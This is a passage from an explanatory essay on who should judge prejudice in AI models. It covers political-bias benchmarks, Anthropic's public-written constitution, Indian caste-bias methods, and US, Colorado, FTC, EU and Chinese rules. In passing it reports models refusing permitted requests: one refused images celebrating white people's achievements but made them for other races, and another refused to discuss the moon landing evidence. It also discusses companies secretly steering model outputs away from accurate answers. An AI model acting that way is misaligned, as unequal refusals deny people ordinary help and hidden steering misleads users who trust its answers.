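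Mowshowitz thinks the five values are good but often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for disputes about prejudice, where few people need guidance on obvious cases. The Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can overrule OpenAI at that level.

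OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Spec therefore describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and publishing it lets outsiders compare their actual behavior with those aims. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing the Spec helps people understand it but doesn't give them a vote on its contents.

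### Measuring political lean

People on the left and right often disagree about what is prejudiced, so a company that favors one side in politics is a less credible judge. Federal purchasing rules now also require political neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their own models' neutrality, but a chatbot could pass them and still rank job applicants unfairly.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, mainly by expressing opinions, covering one side better or inflaming the user. In a sample of real use, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about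 politics, up to 1% of the political responses could have shown bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how well six models handle opposing political views, using thousands of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the scores for even-handedness: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic had a conflict of interest in using its own model as the grader, although that model gave two competitors slightly higher scores than either Claude model.

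Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. A model could also score well on even-handedness by arguing each side equally well when asked, without giving both sides in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers.

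The results of a *Washington Post* test from June 2026 were much less flattering. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50% of its answers, so a company's stated values are evidently a poor guide to how its chatbot will answer.

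But the *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. The online post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* repeated the test, relaxing these conditions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
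| Also without the other writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One fringe question was whether the US should conquer territory for its resources. A question was kept only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule is a reasonable way to find real disputes, but it lets current opinion define the center, so the same answer could count as biased after an election.

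The models still leaned left under the fairer conditions. On a stricter measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although most of them also took right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude, the figure was 29.5%. Two newer models from the same companies scored the answers, and the writer checked a sample by hand. The *Post*'s headline number resulted mostly from its instructions, but OpenAI's figure of 0.01% also understates the problem for people who ask about politics.

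Users can also judge political slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which people overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Trust is useful evidence about fairness, but people may also trust an answer because it leaves out an unwelcome fact.

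Training against prejudice may cause some of the political lean. The writer who repeated the *Post*'s test suggests that much of the hateful text online also praises conservative politicians, so a model trained to avoid hate may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative views. Toxicity filters similarly learned to avoid the word "gay" because it often appears in abuse. The writer didn't test the idea, but if it is right, a company that tries only to remove prejudice can also change how its model treats a political party.

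### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, known as a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write those principles.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the company didn't track. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. On a website, the participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and others they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

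A program called Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. The researchers then ranked each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has 70% of the participants, and 98% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. Then 81% of all participants agree, so the statement would easily win a majority vote. But its group-aware consensus is 0.39, well below 0.723, the lowest score of any statement that got into the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which leaves out this protection for the smaller group.

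This protection can keep out a statement that one group dislikes, but it can't add one that matters a great deal to one group and little to the other. Polis also forms its groups from voting patterns, not from race or disability. If Black participants voted differently from others on only a few statements, they would probably be split between both groups, and their objections would count for little. Nobody can check whether this happened, because the survey company didn't record race.

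The researchers shaped the result in other ways. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, merged similar statements and reworded the winners as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They stopped at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution had that many. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior.

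Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored nearly the same in language and mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility. The public model also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

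These results show that a company can use public input without making its model worse, but not that the public is a better judge of prejudice than Anthropic. The public constitution favored answers based on reliable information, and BBQ rewards a model for answering "unknown" when a question gives too little information, so the lower bias scores may partly reflect caution. The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution.

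### Standards for a country or a culture

A sample of Americans can't settle what counts as prejudice in India, where caste and religion matter more than most benchmarks reflect. In *AMBEDKAR*, Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) took their standard from Articles 14 to 17 of India's constitution, which deal with equality and discrimination. They named the method after B. R. Ambedkar, the constitution's chief architect. Their tests cover six religions and 136 castes, with names from the 2011 census.

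The method corrects a model while it writes. A small model proposes several possible next words. A larger model compares how likely each word is in the original text and in an altered version, such as one with "violent" changed to "peaceful", and picks the word whose probability changes least. In an invented example, changing a sentence about a violent protest to one about a peaceful protest lowers the probability of "Muslim" as the next word from 30% to 5%, but that of "local" only from 20% to 18%, so the program writes "local".

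Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that this lowered their bias score by up to 26.41 percentage points. To calculate the score, they hide group names in news articles, ask a model to fill them in, and count the share it gets right. A model gets a bias score of 100% if it works out that Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, protested against cuts to job quotas, and 0% if it wrongly guesses Muslims. The score measures knowledge at least as much as prejudice, and it would miss the mistake the researchers warn about, where a model wrongly links Muslims with a threat to national security.

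In one example presented as a successful correction, a candidate feels discriminated against in an election. The uncorrected model makes the candidate a Dalit, while the corrected one makes the candidate a teacher. The new version avoids assuming anyone's caste, but it leaves out the reason for the discrimination. India's constitution takes caste into account, since Article 16 lets the state reserve public jobs for disadvantaged groups. A national constitution has more authority than a company's list of principles, but engineers still have to interpret it to turn it into a formula.

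HEIMAT, an August 2026 method by Lan and colleagues, does not need people to list prejudices. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes unfinished sentences, such as one about the job of a young woman who is often at a hospital. The model being corrected supplies words for different groups, and training then makes its predictions more similar across those groups. The method lowered a French model's score on CrowS-Pairs from 57.4 to 50.7, close to the target of 50.

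To adapt HEIMAT to another culture, Lan and colleagues would ask a language model for new sentences with locally relevant details. They are too optimistic in thinking this ensures that the method measures biases actually present in that culture. The model may have learned about the culture mainly from foreigners, and nobody who lives there has to check the sentences. They have also tried the method only in English and French. It could be an easy way to draft a test for local people to correct, but it can't replace their judgment.

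### Five claims to authority

Experts have a strong claim when a label depends on facts. A linguist can tell a greeting in African American English from an insult, and a labor economist knows how many nurses are men. Many bad labels come from ignorance, which experts can correct without ruling on values. But this gives them authority over only part of the decision, because factual knowledge can't settle how much offense to tolerate for the sake of free speech, and experts have political views like everyone else.

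Huang and colleagues argue for involving the people a system may harm, because they often notice problems that its developers miss. But members of a group disagree, and almost anyone can claim to be affected, including an applicant who is turned down for a job because a company has corrected its hiring software. People also don't usually get to judge their own case. Their strongest claim is to give evidence and have somebody answer it. They have a claim to more than that when the labels are for their own dialect, because the main question is then what the words mean to their speakers.

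Democracy offers a way to decide when people can't agree on what is right. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI developers should look for principles people widely consider fair instead of the one true morality. A procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage might produce such principles. But a majority may itself be prejudiced, as majorities once were about women's careers. Countries guard against this by protecting some rights from ordinary votes, and group-aware consensus is a weaker protection of the same kind. Deciding which public should vote is a harder problem when a chatbot has users in many countries, because even a perfectly representative group of Americans would have no mandate from anyone else.

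In practice, companies base their claim to judge prejudice on ownership. OpenAI built its models and is responsible for them, as a newspaper's owner is for what the paper prints, and nobody should be able to force a company to write things it finds repugnant. Critics reply that this comparison ignores scale and Bryson's worry about companies changing language without anyone noticing. Competition weakens the point about scale, since Gemini and ChatGPT gave very different answers to the *Washington Post*'s questions and users can switch between them. But a job applicant can't switch, because the employer chose the software. Ownership therefore justifies a company's refusal to write a racist joke better than it justifies the company setting the standard for screening other employers' applicants.

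Letting each user decide avoids a single standard for everyone. A novelist may need a bigoted character, and a historian may want the prejudices of 1913. But a prejudiced employer could also choose a prejudiced model. Supporters of user choice can accept limits where the choice affects other people, which is roughly the purpose of OpenAI's boundaries. User choice is therefore a good rule for fiction and private questions, provided that users know the default and can change it, but it doesn't entitle an employer to decide what counts as prejudice against applicants.

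## Governments as judges of prejudice

Employers and AI companies have to obey the law, so a government can overrule either of them about what counts as prejudice against an applicant. Governments have recently tried this in two ways. The European Union adopted a duty to look for discrimination in AI systems and correct it, and Colorado attempted to do the same. The US federal government has, since 2025, required its suppliers not to alter a system's output for ideological ends.

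The case for the first duty starts with people who can't protect themselves. A rejected applicant can't compare their rejection with thousands of others, and an employer who could may not want to know the result. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and about 20 colleagues give the example of iTutorGroup, which agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. Age discrimination was already illegal, so nobody needed a new definition of prejudice. The attorneys general add that such laws express value judgments that legislatures reached democratically, which no AI company can claim about its own rules.

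The case for the second duty resembles Bryson's worry about secret editing. Someone who asks a factual question usually wants the answer, whatever the developer thinks the world should be like, and can't easily tell when the developer has changed it. In practice, officials enforcing a ban on hidden changes need some idea of what the answer should have been, even though the ban seems to require them only to check for tampering and not to decide which associations are prejudices.

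### What the US government will buy

President Trump introduced the second duty in July 2025 with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and science, and admits uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

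This exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. If a civil servant asks for a feminist reading of a novel, the model may supply one because the user prompted the judgment. A vendor can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. A company that openly told its model to avoid stereotypes could therefore comply with the second principle, as long as the model still answered factual questions truthfully. But a document in a purchasing officer's files isn't "readily accessible" to the person typing the question, and the order doesn't explain how a vendor should give that person access.

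The order's definition of DEI causes more trouble. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, and discrimination by race or sex, which US law already forbids in many settings. It also includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists designed the Implicit Association Test to measure unconscious bias, and they disagree about how well it works. An accurate answer that described the evidence on both sides could follow the first principle, but it could break the second if an agency treated the concept of unconscious bias as dogma.

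Some of the order's examples are stronger than its definition. Besides Gemini's Vikings, it mentions a model that refused to create images celebrating the achievements of white people but created them for people of other races, which is unequal treatment by almost anyone's standard. Fiction is harder to judge. Gadhia and colleagues couldn't find a simple imbalance in the training examples to explain why their model's stories came to overrepresent women in most jobs. Because the order forbids only intentional judgments, an agency would have to find out what the developers intended.

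The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025, M-26-04) repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Every vendor has to provide its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model was made and tested, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

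An agency may also request the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a description of the content filters, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. One test the memo mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic's test of even-handedness does. Agencies can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal one, which as written would include Colorado and the European Union. But the memo sets no passing score and tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practical. An agency would therefore learn about an edit to a model's representations mainly from the vendor's description of it.

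Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Soon after the order, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, warned that agencies would withhold contracts from companies that didn't match the agencies' own definitions of truth and neutrality. Both criticisms can be right, because without a common test, a vendor may pass by grading its own work until an official dislikes an answer. The vendor then has no score to cite in its defense.

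The order's standard is vague, but a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and must then pay for removing the model. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market, but a company that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for all of them to keep a federal contract.

### Drafting the contracts

The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, has been trying to write the principles into contracts. Its draft would require vendors to prove that they comply and to accept government testing, according to Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on the *New York Post*. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told the agency that the draft relied on vague standards and would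 be hard to implement. It argued that perfect accuracy is impossible because language models give probabilistic answers, and asked that vendors be required to make "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. The rules were still a draft at the start of August 2026.

The industry is right about vagueness but overstates the problem of accuracy. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should admit uncertainty, which it can do without always being right. A promise of reasonable efforts would work well for factual mistakes, since every model makes them. It would help less with neutrality, because two companies could try equally hard to meet opposite ideas of neutrality.

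Vendors also have reason to fear that the government will use the word "woke" loosely. Sun Media recounts that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and for a time ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's AI, not about stereotypes.

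The Pentagon has since issued its own guidance, an October 20 memo with three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials use the first to choose how much information to demand, the second to tell bidders which documents to supply, and the third to put the principles into the contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. This flexibility is sensible for software as different as a chatbot and a tool that summarizes cyberattacks, but it also means that two offices could judge the same answer differently.

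### Colorado's first law and its second

Colorado had started with the opposite duty in SB 24-205, a law enacted on May 17, 2024. It required companies that build or use AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, education, housing and health care. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

In an order on state AI laws of December 11, 2025, Trump singled out Colorado's act as an example of a law that could "force AI models to produce false results", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the act on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act forced developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to PPC Land's *FTC move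 could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

That argument differs from the claim about false results, and in one respect it is stronger. Colorado's act exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Someone who thinks the law should never treat people differently by race could object to that exemption even if every output were true. Supporters could answer that inviting more people to apply takes nothing from anyone who was already going to apply.

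The legislature replaced the act before any court settled the question. On April 27 the court had ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the act until the state finished writing rules and the court issued its ruling. The replacement, SB 26-189, was enacted on May 14 and concentrates on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, however, the April order also covers any law that amends the first one. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October, while the attorney general prepared a hearing on draft rules.

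Levy (2026) writes in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that lawmakers in other states have also stepped back from broad attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them, and returned with narrower bills. Connecticut chose a modest alternative. Mills reports that, since October 1, 2026, its law has made explicit that an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system. The law leaves the judgment to the courts that already decide such claims, without creating a new definition of prejudice for AI.

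### The theory of "truthful outputs"

The December order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the deadline was 90 days. The commissioners approved a proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), by two votes to none and released it on July 1, 2026. It appeared in the government's official journal on July 7 and was open for comment until the end of the month. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

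The proposal applies an old law against deceptive practices to the design of AI models. Companies advertise their systems as accurate and helpful, so users expect the best answer the system can give. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal misleads those users. The FTC's example is a model trained to "correct" what its developer sees as historical injustices in the facts. Under the proposal, ordinary mistakes don't count as deception, because they come from technical limits, not a hidden aim. Companies also can't use a state law to justify deception, and federal law overrides any state law that requires it. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

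The commissioners wrote in a footnote that the replacement act "poses many of the same concerns". Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* identifies the section they object to. The FTC believes this section still exposes AI companies to liability when a customer uses their product in a discriminatory way, and that a company might distort its product's output to avoid that risk.

The theory depends on what users expect, and the evidence for that is thin. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI output without further checking more than 90% of the time, which it takes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. But people may skip a check because the answer doesn't matter much, or because they can see that it is right. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups point to surveys in which Americans say they distrust AI. The FTC also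 accepts, in a remark quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, that a chatbot user might expect a balance of accuracy with qualities such as brevity and relevance. Most people presumably also expect a product to obey the law, as the attorneys general argue.

### Whether correcting a disparity makes a model lie

To test the central claim, suppose a program estimates each rental applicant's chance of paying rent on time for a year, and two groups of 100 people apply.

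| Estimated chance of paying on time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 people | 30 people |
| 70% | 40 people | 70 people |

The landlord accepts everyone with an estimated 90% chance of paying on time, 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. If the estimates are right, nine of these 90 tenants will pay late. The company that makes the program now wants the landlord to accept 60 people from group B as well, and it has at least three ways to do this.

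| Correction | What the landlord reads for 30 more people in group B | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise their estimates with no new evidence | 90% | No, because about nine will pay late and the estimate implies three |
| Leave their estimates alone and recommend accepting them | 70% | Yes, but the landlord gets about nine more late payers |
| Discover that dismissed eviction cases had wrongly lowered their estimates, and fix this | 90% | Yes, and the old estimate was false |

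The first correction is the kind of deception the FTC describes. The second contains no false statement, but it has a drawback, and apart from any deception it may be illegal in the United States, where housing law generally forbids landlords to choose tenants by race. The third makes the program more accurate. So correcting a disparity can make a system's output false only when the company changes an estimate that was right. Determining whether an estimate was right takes more evidence than the fact that the two groups' results are unequal or that a developer has changed them.

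Much of the bias described in earlier sections belongs with the third correction. When a hiring program treats equally qualified applicants differently by race or sex, as the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments did, removing the difference suppresses no fact about them. The Lawyers' Committee makes a similar point with a screening system that accepts white renters and rejects Black renters in the same situation. The FTC's own theory might even require a correction, because a company that sells software to find the best candidate, knowing that it favors one race among equally qualified candidates, is misleading the employer who buys it.

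The best support for the FTC is Wang and colleagues' finding that instructing a model to be unbiased could make it falsely deny that women were overrepresented in an occupation. But researchers wrote that instruction, and Colorado's act concerned decisions about people, not questions about the workforce. The Lawyers' Committee notes that the FTC cites no documented case in which a user was deceived because of an attempt to follow a civil rights law or a state AI law.

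The other side exaggerates too. Some of the changes companies make to comply with discrimination laws reduce accuracy, if accuracy means predicting outcomes as well as possible, but the attorneys general write that none do. A lender, for example, has to ignore race even where it would improve a prediction. The Lawyers' Committee argues that language models predict words and aren't designed to provide the truth. That fairly describes how they learn, but it doesn't excuse a company that advertises accurate answers and secretly makes them less accurate.

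The FTC's own exception also weakens the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. A company may pursue another goal if it says so clearly and keeps saying so, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains. A developer could therefore comply with both laws by obeying Colorado's and telling its users, so the two don't directly conflict. Arnold & Porter point out that the FTC could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the federal law's purpose, because some adjustments are hard to disclose fully. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state law, and no court has yet ruled on the theory.

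Some critics object to both duties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that the FTC is making itself an arbiter of truth, since it would have to decide what counts as "the best possible output" or an ideological distortion. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue as well that choosing what a model will say is a form of speech, which the Constitution protects. The objection is strongest for a chatbot's answers about politics and weaker for a landlord's software, because that software's output is a decision about someone else's home.

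### Europe's duty to examine the data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to look for bias before release. These systems include many that screen job applicants, assess credit or grade students. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or basic rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, and suit the place where the system will be used.

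Two of these demands can conflict. Hospital records in which 90% of the nurses are women may represent a country's hospitals accurately, but a program that learns from them to prefer women for nursing jobs would still discriminate against men. Article 10 doesn't require the developer to change the 90% figure, and a developer could keep the records and prevent the program from using sex. The article therefore regulates the data without requiring anyone to falsify them, which answers much of the complaint about "truthful outputs".

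It also favors awareness over blindness. European law tightly restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and a company that holds no such data can't check whether its system treats different groups alike. The article allows a developer of a high-risk system to use these data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, won't work. It must also limit access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The developer may therefore see the attribute to stop the system from acting on it, much as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommended.

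Most developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, though regulators can demand their records and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software. It also proposed letting developers and users of other AI systems handle sensitive data to detect and correct bias. That would matter for general chatbots, such as one that makes every nurse in its stories a woman, because Article 10 covers them only if someone builds them into a high-risk system.

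### China's rules on what a model may learn

China's government regulates training data more extensively than the US or the EU. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. This duty covers the choice of training data and algorithm design as well as the output. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power or national unity.

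A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard the following year, sets numerical limits for developers. They may not collect text from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The problems reviewers look for include discrimination, subversion and damage to the country's image.

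These thresholds are clear, but counting bad items is a poor way to find a stereotype. A thousand polite sentences about female nurses would all pass, and together they would teach the model that nurses are women. The aims in the combined list can also conflict. A report that officials had mistreated an ethnic minority could be evidence of discrimination, yet a reviewer could remove it as a threat to national unity. Members of that minority have little chance to dispute the decision, because the government that sets the standard also judges complaints against itself.

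### When the government changes

| Rule | Who decides what is wrong | What it reaches | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | The president, then each agency | Output, with questions about training | Vendors' documents and users' complaints |
| FTC proposal | The FTC, then the courts | Undisclosed steering of output | Investigations and lawsuits |
| Colorado's 2024 act | The legislature and attorney general | Decisions about people | State enforcement, which never began |
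| EU Article 10 | EU discrimination law | Training and test data | Developers' own checks, then regulators |
| China's measures | Central government agencies | Training data, design and output | Samples with fixed pass rates |

None of these rules sets a test for a model's internal representations, and researchers have argued for ten years about what editing those representations does. An official who checks only documents and output could approve a model like the one in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, which treated Black and white applicants equally until a different instruction made it treat them unequally again.

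The rules also differ in how long they are likely to last. A president can cancel an executive order in a day. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but a later government could use the same contract clauses, disclosure forms and power to terminate against a different list of dogmas. Supporters of the 2025 order might then regret giving officials the power to decide what is neutral. In December 2025 the FTC reversed itself in a related area, setting aside an order it had imposed on the AI writing company Rytr a year earlier. EU law is slower to change because both the Parliament and the member states' governments normally have to agree, and China's standard is stable largely because no election can replace the people who set it.

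A company that filters its training data to satisfy one government may have to retrain the model to satisfy the next. This gives developers a practical reason to prefer corrections that are easy to reverse, such as a system prompt or an edit that runs only during hiring decisions.
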